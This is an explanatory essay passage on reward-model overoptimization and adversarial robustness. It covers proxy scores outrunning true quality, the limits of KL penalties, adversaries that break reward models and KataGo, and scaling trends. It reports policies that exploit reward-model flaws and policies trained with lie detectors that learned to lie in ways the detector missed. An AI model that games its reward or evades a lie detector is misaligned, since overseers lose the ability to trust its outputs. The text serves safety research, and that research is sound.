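Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Searching beyond 147 makes the chosen answers worse, and at 24 million they are no better than a random one. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress throughout.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. Lowering β in the example from 0.25 to 0.2, with α unchanged, raises the peak to 1.25 and moves it from 147 answers to about 1,400. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size of reward model. The peak there is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), so even a small reduction in β can allow much more training before the peak. The gain falls back to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance.

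Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The effect of the amount of training data was harder to model. Reward models improved with more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiment produced no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset.

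True quality can fall as the proxy score rises only if the relation between the two changes as the policy moves. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it long after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. An answer with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The proxy overstates the gain, but true quality still rises.

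A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more in this setup. This is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

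The usual defense against overoptimization is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. With a penalty coefficient λ, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a flaw that earns it one point more than the others. With a KL penalty of weight λ = 0.2, the optimal policy gives such answers about 1.5% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it gives them 69% of the time. The penalty works well against flaws that are sufficiently rare or raise the score only slightly, but a modest reduction in its strength can make a rare flaw appear in most answers.

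Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely. The paper treats the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. The probability that the original policy produces an answer with a large error falls exponentially as the error grows if the error is light-tailed, and more slowly if it is heavy-tailed.

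To see why the tail matters, take a policy that behaves exactly like the original except that it gives an answer with an error of at least *t* with probability *c*/*t*. These answers raise the average reward by about *c* or more. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{error}>t)}.$$

Let *c* be 10 and *t* be a million. If the chance of an error above *t* falls as *t*⁻³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.0003 nats. If it falls as *e*⁻ᵗ, a light tail, the divergence is about 10 nats. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers have no more true value than before. Such a policy would also be hard to catch by testing, since in this example it differs from the original on only one answer in 100,000.

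If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would incur a penalty of more than 13 nats and gain about 0.02 points of reward.

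If errors are light-tailed, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, because the features that produce a large error also tend to make an answer bad. They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic case, but it can create a new misspecification. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

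### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Reward models trained separately may have different flaws, so developers can average their scores or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies found that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. In the paper's own measurements, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers that an adversary had optimized. Disagreement is therefore a good warning of extreme failures, but it mostly adds noise as a constant penalty during training, which may be why ensembles don't prevent reward hacking.

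Another defense is to keep collecting human comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers split a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

$$d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

At the distance where a single reward model has lost its entire gain, splitting the run into two rounds would give a score almost 1.9 times the single-model peak. The researchers did not test this projection. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. FAR.AI was also less confident about this defense, because a policy may find new flaws faster than people can correct them, and because reward models still gave high scores to gibberish after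 developers had retrained them repeatedly.

### Adversarial training for reward models

Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia and Georgia Tech looked for a reward model's flaws before the policy could find them. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to write answers that score above average on the target reward model and as low as possible on a second one. A low score from the second model is a rough check that the answer really is bad.

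The attack worked on three of the strongest reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was worse in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for its Nemotron 340B. The Skywork model could give high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation.

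The same experiment gives some reason to doubt general-purpose language models as judges. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human verdict on 71% of the pairs that fooled Llama-Nemotron. Humans preferred the better answer in 83% of those pairs, but Llama 405B did so in only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the adversarial answers may fool such judges too. A judge also had to prefer the same answer in both orders of presentation, so some of the gap between Llama 405B and the humans may come from inconsistency. Either way, a developer who used Llama 405B to audit this reward model would have missed most of the failures that people noticed.

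To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 adversarial answers with ordinary good ones, labeled the ordinary answers as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in conventional RLHF, and training was more stable than with the ensembles. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

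On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, although one of the two models tolerated far more optimization pressure than the other. Average accuracy on a fixed test is weak evidence of how well a reward model will hold up when a policy trains against it.

The repair is limited because the adversary can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Adding many more than 1,000 examples also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. FAR.AI cites image classifiers from 2017 that resisted the usual attacks after adversarial training but remained highly vulnerable to adversarial examples generated using another network.

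### Lie detectors as a training signal

A better reward model doesn't help if the judgments it learns from are wrong. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which people prefer a lie unless someone alerts them to it. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app's assistant has an internal log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

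Their lie detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of the original language model. After training it on 5% of the data, they used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. Simulated labelers chose between answers according to these values, and the researchers trained policies on the choices.

Suppose the detector catches 70% of lies. A policy that lied without regard to the detector would earn an average of

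$$0.3\times 2-0.7\times 1=-0.1,$$

far less than the 1 point for telling the truth. In fact, lying at random would pay only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. But when the detection rate was below about 70%, reinforcement learning produced policies that lied in more than 85% of their answers. They had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. Since the detector read the original model's activations, the trained policies could evade it only through their choice of words.

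Three things made honesty more likely.

- **A better detector.** With a detection rate of 95%, only 8% of the policy's answers were lies. With a rate of 57%, 93% were.
- **A stronger KL penalty.** At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. With a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed the same evasive template.
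- **Less exploration.** Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries out its own answers during training, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

A more powerful reward model generally made the policies lie more, because it reproduced the labelers' preferences more accurately, including their preference for lies that the detector missed. In this case the flaw was in the detector, and a more accurate reward model taught the policy to exploit it.

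In a talk for FAR.AI, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025), Cundy presented the method as both promising and dangerous, depending mostly on the detector's accuracy. The precautions Cundy and Gleave recommend include a detection rate above 90% and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. The experiments covered one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method could work better or worse on larger models, because detectors tend to work better on them, but the models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. The researchers also doubt that strong KL penalties are practical for frontier models, where developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

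### Whether a KL penalty and fresh feedback are enough

One reader of FAR.AI's essay objected that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model, because the reward model only has to be right about the answers the policy gives now. If the policy exploits a flaw, the flawed answers will appear in the next batch people judge, and the reward model will learn from the correction. A KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far between updates. On this view, a fragile reward model only needs more human labels, and larger models have so far needed fewer.

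The objection holds only if people can recognize the flawed answers and mistakes made before the next update do little harm. The reader stated both conditions, and the second is Christiano's low-stakes assumption.

Gleave agreed that enough rounds of feedback would probably produce an accurate reward model, but he questioned how many it would take. The number of labels needed is manageable if one correction fixes a whole family of flaws, but it could grow exponentially if most flaws need their own corrections. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. He pointed out that models remain vulnerable even after adversarial training, which searches for their failures on purpose, and saw no reason why RLHF would do better when it searches for them only incidentally.

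He was most worried about developers who want a model to perform far better than any human. Drawing out abilities the model already learned from human text isn't enough for that, so they need to run reinforcement learning for much longer. People can't label enough new answers for such a long run, so the developers have to rely on the reward model, and the policy exploits it.

The evidence favors the objector for moderate amounts of training. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times as long as was optimal, and in their synthetic test fewer than 10% of its answers counted as successful attacks, which made ordinary training a much weaker attack than an adversary built for the purpose. Many of the other answers were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

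Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not entirely remove the problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the results of such methods rise and fall along the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. The lie-detector experiments also show that fresh labels can't correct the policy if the labelers make the same mistake every time.

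As a compromise, Gleave suggested that developers train the policy against the current reward model, have people judge the results, and retrain the reward model on those judgments. They would then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and train it again, repeating the cycle until people approved of the outcome. The final policy would never have been rewarded for behavior that people had rejected. He expected this to need much more human feedback than ordinary RLHF, and thought the difference would be a good measure of the extra work that fragile reward models create.

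## Whether greater capability brings robustness

Fragile reward models would be less of a worry if they became robust simply by becoming more capable. Adversarial examples might be a symptom of incompetence, in which case a network that recognized images or judged answers as well as people do would be no easier to fool than people are. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, safety researchers have often assumed that greater capability would bring robustness. A good test of this assumption is a system that already outperforms every human at a task, such as a program that plays the board game Go.

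Go programs ought to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a zero-sum game, so the whole purpose of training is to beat an opponent who looks for weaknesses, and a perfectly robust player would not have to sacrifice ordinary strength. The best programs also search ahead before each move, and with unlimited time that search would find perfect play.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an effort to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit. The researchers estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with at least 128 visits per move.

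Researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, and it could query KataGo's network on any position but not read the network's parameters.

1. The adversary starts with random parameters and plays against the frozen copy. It trains only on its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. To choose a move, it searches ahead and queries KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
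3. Once it wins more than half its games, the researchers give it a stronger opponent, first from later stages of KataGo's training and then with more and more search. In the search stages it has to win 75% of its games to move on.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It left a few stray stones inside KataGo's territory, which made that territory worthless under the scoring rules. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then passed and won on points. The researchers had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play and were using rules it had trained on, which counts against some people's suspicion that KataGo was following the human custom of agreeing to remove such stones. When they patched KataGo so that it could pass only if passing could not change the result, this adversary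 lost all 1,000 games.

Training against the patched program produced a different attack. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it whole. For most of the game KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute, although a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

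| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, a factor of about 2,400, lowers the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points. More search does make KataGo harder to exploit, but at 10 million visits one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for a practical defense.

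These win rates come from the paper's final 2023 version. FAR.AI's March 2023 essay gives 76% for 10 million visits, which differs from the paper's figure by two wins in 50 games.

The adversary is a bad Go player that human amateurs beat easily, but its attack also worked against programs it had never played. The final version of the paper reports that it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while the essay gives about 3% for both. A Go expert among the researchers did far better with the same idea. After studying the adversary's games, he won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack on several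 more programs.

At DeepMind, Timbers and colleagues independently exploited a replica of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. They won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits. Two unrelated codebases are unlikely to share a bug, so Wang and colleagues blame the training method. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it probably encountered few of these rings, in which case they had almost no effect on its average performance.

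### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it was again winning, in 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on a network from the end of 2023, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They also tried two defenses of their own.

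The researchers trained the old adversary further against the developers' defense, raising its win rate from 0% to 91% at 512 visits with 19% as much compute as the defense had used. At 4,096 visits it won 65% of games. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a sequence where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. Training this second adversary took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The paper gives the second adversary's win rate at 512 visits as 75% in one place and 91% in another, and the adversary did less well against deeper search.

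The second defense was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained a new adversary against the result. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when the final KataGo used 65,536 visits. A new adversary trained outside these rounds, with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It used another variant of the ring. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not reliably apply what it had learned about one variant to the next.

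The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness by leading the network to learn a local rule that fails for large groups. The transformer reached professional strength, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

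The defenses did make some attacks harder. The outside adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The undefended KataGo had lost 97% of games to the original attack at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In their repeated training, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find attacks faster.

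The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks matters a great deal for alignment. A learned judge can do well against one known trick, but a policy trained against the judge's scores keeps adapting, as the retrained Go adversaries did.

### Model size and the cost of attack

Go is one narrow domain, and a trend is more informative than a single broken system. In its 2023 essay, FAR.AI called for scaling laws for robustness, reasoning that the gap between capability and robustness will widen if robustness improves more slowly with scale.

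In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness changes with scale in language models of up to about 14 billion parameters. For most tests, they turned the models into classifiers, for example to recognize spam. An attack appended a short string of tokens to an input and counted as successful only if the model had classified the original input correctly. The figures here are from the paper's 2025 conference version.

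Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On movie reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and when the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Robustness rose steadily with size on a test of refusing harmful requests, but those models had already been through safety training, and the researchers suspect the larger ones had learned more from it.

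In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute, because each example costs more to process. To compare attack with defense, the researchers plotted the compute *A* an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute *D* the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the curves are roughly straight, which corresponds to

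$$A = c\,D^{s}.$$

The slope *s* was below 1 for every model size studied. If the slope were a hypothetical 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. If both sides double their spending, attacks succeed more often.

Defenses that used the same share of the original training compute protected larger models better than smaller ones. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from small models and short attack strings, but it is one of the better reasons to hope that scale will help, provided that developers also use adversarial training.

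For images, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated the compute needed to match human robustness on CIFAR10, where Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% accuracy under attack in 2017. Even with unlimited training images, it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then used for AI. The fitted curves level off near 90% accuracy, roughly the human score, partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Scale does improve robustness here, but matching humans on this task, which people find easy, would take an infeasible amount of compute.

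### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so developers can spend more compute on each answer by letting the model reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini under attack. As reasoning increased, the success rate of many attacks fell toward zero, although there were important exceptions. The researchers had not adversarially trained the models for these tasks or adapted the method to the type of attack. Of the results so far, this comes closest to showing that robustness can be a by-product of capability.

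Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When the intermediate steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Length alone could produce this effect. If each step had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, a chain of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of doing so, even if the final answer was a refusal.

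*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size don't explain the pattern. The paper hypothesizes that reasoning helps a model apply its safety instructions to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. If so, adversarial training, or even light fine-tuning on attacked data, would make later reasoning more effective. KataGo partly fits this pattern, since eight times as much search nearly eliminated the outside adversary's wins against the adversarially trained version, while the version without adversarial training kept losing at far higher visit counts.

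This defense takes a lot of compute for a reward model, which may have to score millions of answers during training and would need to reason about each one.

### Accuracy against robustness

Greater capability might even reduce robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2019) shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a simplified setting.

Suppose each input is labeled +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each equal 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

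An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can make each weak feature point toward the wrong label exactly as strongly as it used to point toward the right one, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks just like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. To get the ordinary input right, the classifier has to get the attacked one wrong. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is δ, its accuracy under attack can be at most

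$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta,$$

so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% of attacked inputs right.

FAR.AI's essay calls the resulting loss of performance a "robustness tax". In image recognition, DensePure, a leading defense in 2022, classified 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, a level that undefended models had reached four years earlier. It came with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image would not alter its answer, but for one size of change still invisible to people, its answers were both correct and guaranteed on only 54.6% of images. The essay also cites a 2019 result by Tramèr and colleagues that resistance to one kind of attack can reduce resistance to another. If the tax persists, the most capable system at any given time may be among the more vulnerable, because its developers chose not to give up performance for robustness.

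The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy is not fixed, however. The essay cites experiments in which deeper networks became more robust with little effect on ordinary accuracy, and others in which additional unlabeled images improved accuracy under attack more than ordinary accuracy. The conflict in the example would also disappear if the classifier could use a second strong feature that was always right. Photographs must contain something like that, since people recognize the panda in both the original and the altered image. More capable systems could find such features, but ordinary training doesn't favor them over fragile ones that predict equally well. The trade-off also can't explain KataGo's weakness, because a perfect Go player would be both strong and robust.

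### FAR.AI's three futures

In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI that reshapes the economy and society), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

The first future could come about through a sudden insight or through gradual progress alongside capability. None of the later work on Go, images or language models contains such an insight. Gradual progress has better support, mainly from the reasoning experiments. But in 2025 Bukharin and colleagues broke three leading reward models, and in 2026 OpenAI was still relying heavily on containment. FAR.AI thought a solution unlikely within a decade if progress continued at its past rate. For anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years, 20% now looks too high, though it remains reasonable for someone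 who expects to wait decades and thinks today's vulnerabilities show how limited today's systems are.

FAR.AI argued for the second future on the grounds that transformative AI would bring far more money for defense and automate much of the research. It compared the problem to cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, is still thought to be secure in practice. The attackers' shrinking advantage in experiments by Howe and colleagues fits this comparison, although attackers were still ahead at every size tested. The analogy is imperfect because cryptographers could study one fixed cipher for decades, while AI developers keep replacing their models.

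The third future requires only that attacks keep improving as fast as defenses. Intelligent people have lost their savings or their lives to cults, so intelligence alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Perfect robustness is possible in very small domains such as tic-tac-toe, where a program can work out every line of play, but the Go results suggest that it soon becomes impossible as domains get larger. If no technical defense exists, FAR.AI expected AI systems and their owners to rely on deterrence, agreements not to attack one another, or the dominance of one system.

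The second and third futures end differently, but in both, the models that train and check the first transformative system would still be exploitable. Its developers may be able to keep outside attackers away by disconnecting it from the network, but those models have to interact with it. FAR.AI gave these two futures a combined probability of 80%.

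## Attacks without limits on the input

The adversary that beat KataGo could play any legal move. Most research on image classifiers lets attackers make only tiny changes to a picture that the model already handles correctly. A policy in training is not limited to tiny changes, and the world can also change by more than that, so a defense against tiny changes may do little for alignment.

### The norm-bounded threat model

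In the norm-bounded threat model, the attacker receives an ordinary input *x* with correct label *y* and adds a perturbation δ that raises the model's loss as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation. With *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any one pixel, as in the panda attack, and with *p* = 2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The allowed inputs form a ball of radius ε around *x*.

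The main attraction of this rule is that nobody has to label the altered pictures. If ε is small enough, an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so a computer can create and score millions of attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain that Goodfellow and colleagues meant the bounded attack as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best methods trained models directly against bounded attacks and did not seem to help against anything else.

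Norms are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. A person would barely notice a photograph shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift is usually a large change in any of these norms. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

Small perturbations are still worth testing, because a model that resists every attack must also resist the small ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), attackers can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

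### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues (Goodfellow was one of them) sorted attackers by what they may submit.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
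| Non-suspicious | Anything that seems real to a person | An advertisement that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Well over fifty papers on defenses had used the norm-bounded rules, often citing security as the reason. Yet Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers needed their changes to be undetectable. The usual example was a self-driving car fooled by tiny alterations to a stop sign. An attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

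Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' digit network against changes beyond the limit it was built for. The network was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer's team changed only the background, leaving each digit and a narrow margin around it untouched, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, and typically needed only six tries even though this attack used no knowledge of the network.

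An attacker may not have to modify the input. In what the paper calls the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defense that lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90% makes this attack easier, because it reduces the average number of tries from 20 to 10. Many of the defenses in the survey did lower ordinary accuracy. Even a tiny error rate doesn't give much protection against a more capable search. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, an adversary reliably found errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million.

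Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors on one point. They argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if its mistakes fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. He replied that volume is mostly irrelevant. The errors that the panda attack finds have no volume at all, but the attacker can calculate exactly where they are. In his view, developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and weigh the two error rates accordingly:

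$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{ordinary}}+q\,e_{\text{attack}},$$

where *q* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if *q* was at least 7.1%. A reward model faces a policy's search throughout training, so *q* is close to 1, but the relevant error rate is the one on answers the policy can find, which may lie far outside any ball.

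### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018, researchers at Google and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker could change an input. An unrestricted adversarial example can be any input whose correct label is clear to people. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set a task that people find trivial, telling a bird from a bicycle.

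1. A defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and publishes its code and parameters.
2. Attackers submit any picture they like. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models.
3. At least three people judge each picture, and the organizers discard it unless all of them are certain what it shows.
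4. If the judges agree on one label and the model gives the other, the defense is broken.

In symbols, let *U* be the set of unambiguous pictures, *h*(*x*) the judges' label and *f*(*x*) the model's answer. A defense succeeds if

$$f(x)\in\{h(x),\ \text{abstain}\}\quad\text{for every } x\in U.$$

The attacker can use any input in the set *U*, not just those within a ball around a given example, and the defense loses if it makes a single confident mistake. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

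The abstention rule makes this goal less hopeless, because a model only has to recognize that a picture is strange, not understand it. The rules also required a model to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so defenders couldn't submit one that always abstains. A reward model could abstain in a similar way by giving a low score to any answer it is unsure about. Brown and colleagues wanted models that never make confident mistakes because such models would be safe from accidents as well as attacks.

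Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. Their code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each model's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Rotated and shifted | Small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network trained for the task | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% |
| Standard network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% |
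| Qin and Uesato's defense, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two standard networks were about equally vulnerable to small pixel changes, but one was far more robust to rotation than the other. Robustness to one kind of change is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to another. In a parallel test on digits, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method scored 0% on rotated and shifted images, no better than an undefended network.

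Qin and Uesato's perfect scores seemed to complete the warm-up. By April 2020, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, the organizers were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* still showed no code changes since September 2020 when viewed in December 2025, and the contest apparently never opened, so it is unknown whether the winning defense would have survived attackers who could choose their own methods. The organizers had warned that a defense could beat fixed attacks without being robust, and they proved it with a few lines of code that stopped both small-perturbation attacks by adding random noise and hiding the model's confidence scores.

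### Altered, generated and natural examples

Semantic attacks change something that a person could describe, such as an object's pose, the lighting or the wording of a message. Rotation is a simple example, and it halved the accuracy of the contest's standard network. In text, spammers have long misspelled the words that filters look for. Researchers built a filter that resisted this, but Gilmer and colleagues noted years later that no spam filter was perfect. Language models now face attacks that rephrase a request or invent a context for it, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated search does.

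Early attacks on images changed one property at a time, for example shape, texture or color, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025). Generative models allow much broader changes. In 2018, Song and colleagues published a method that creates pictures from scratch. The attacker tells a generator to draw, say, a bicycle, and then adjusts the generator's random starting numbers until a classifier mistakes the picture for something else. The instruction has to stay fixed, because otherwise the search could produce a picture of a bird, which the classifier would correctly label as a bird.

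Newer attacks use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes an attack that uses the classifier's gradient to nudge the picture toward the wrong label after each step, and then blends in a noisy version of a reference image to keep the content recognizable.

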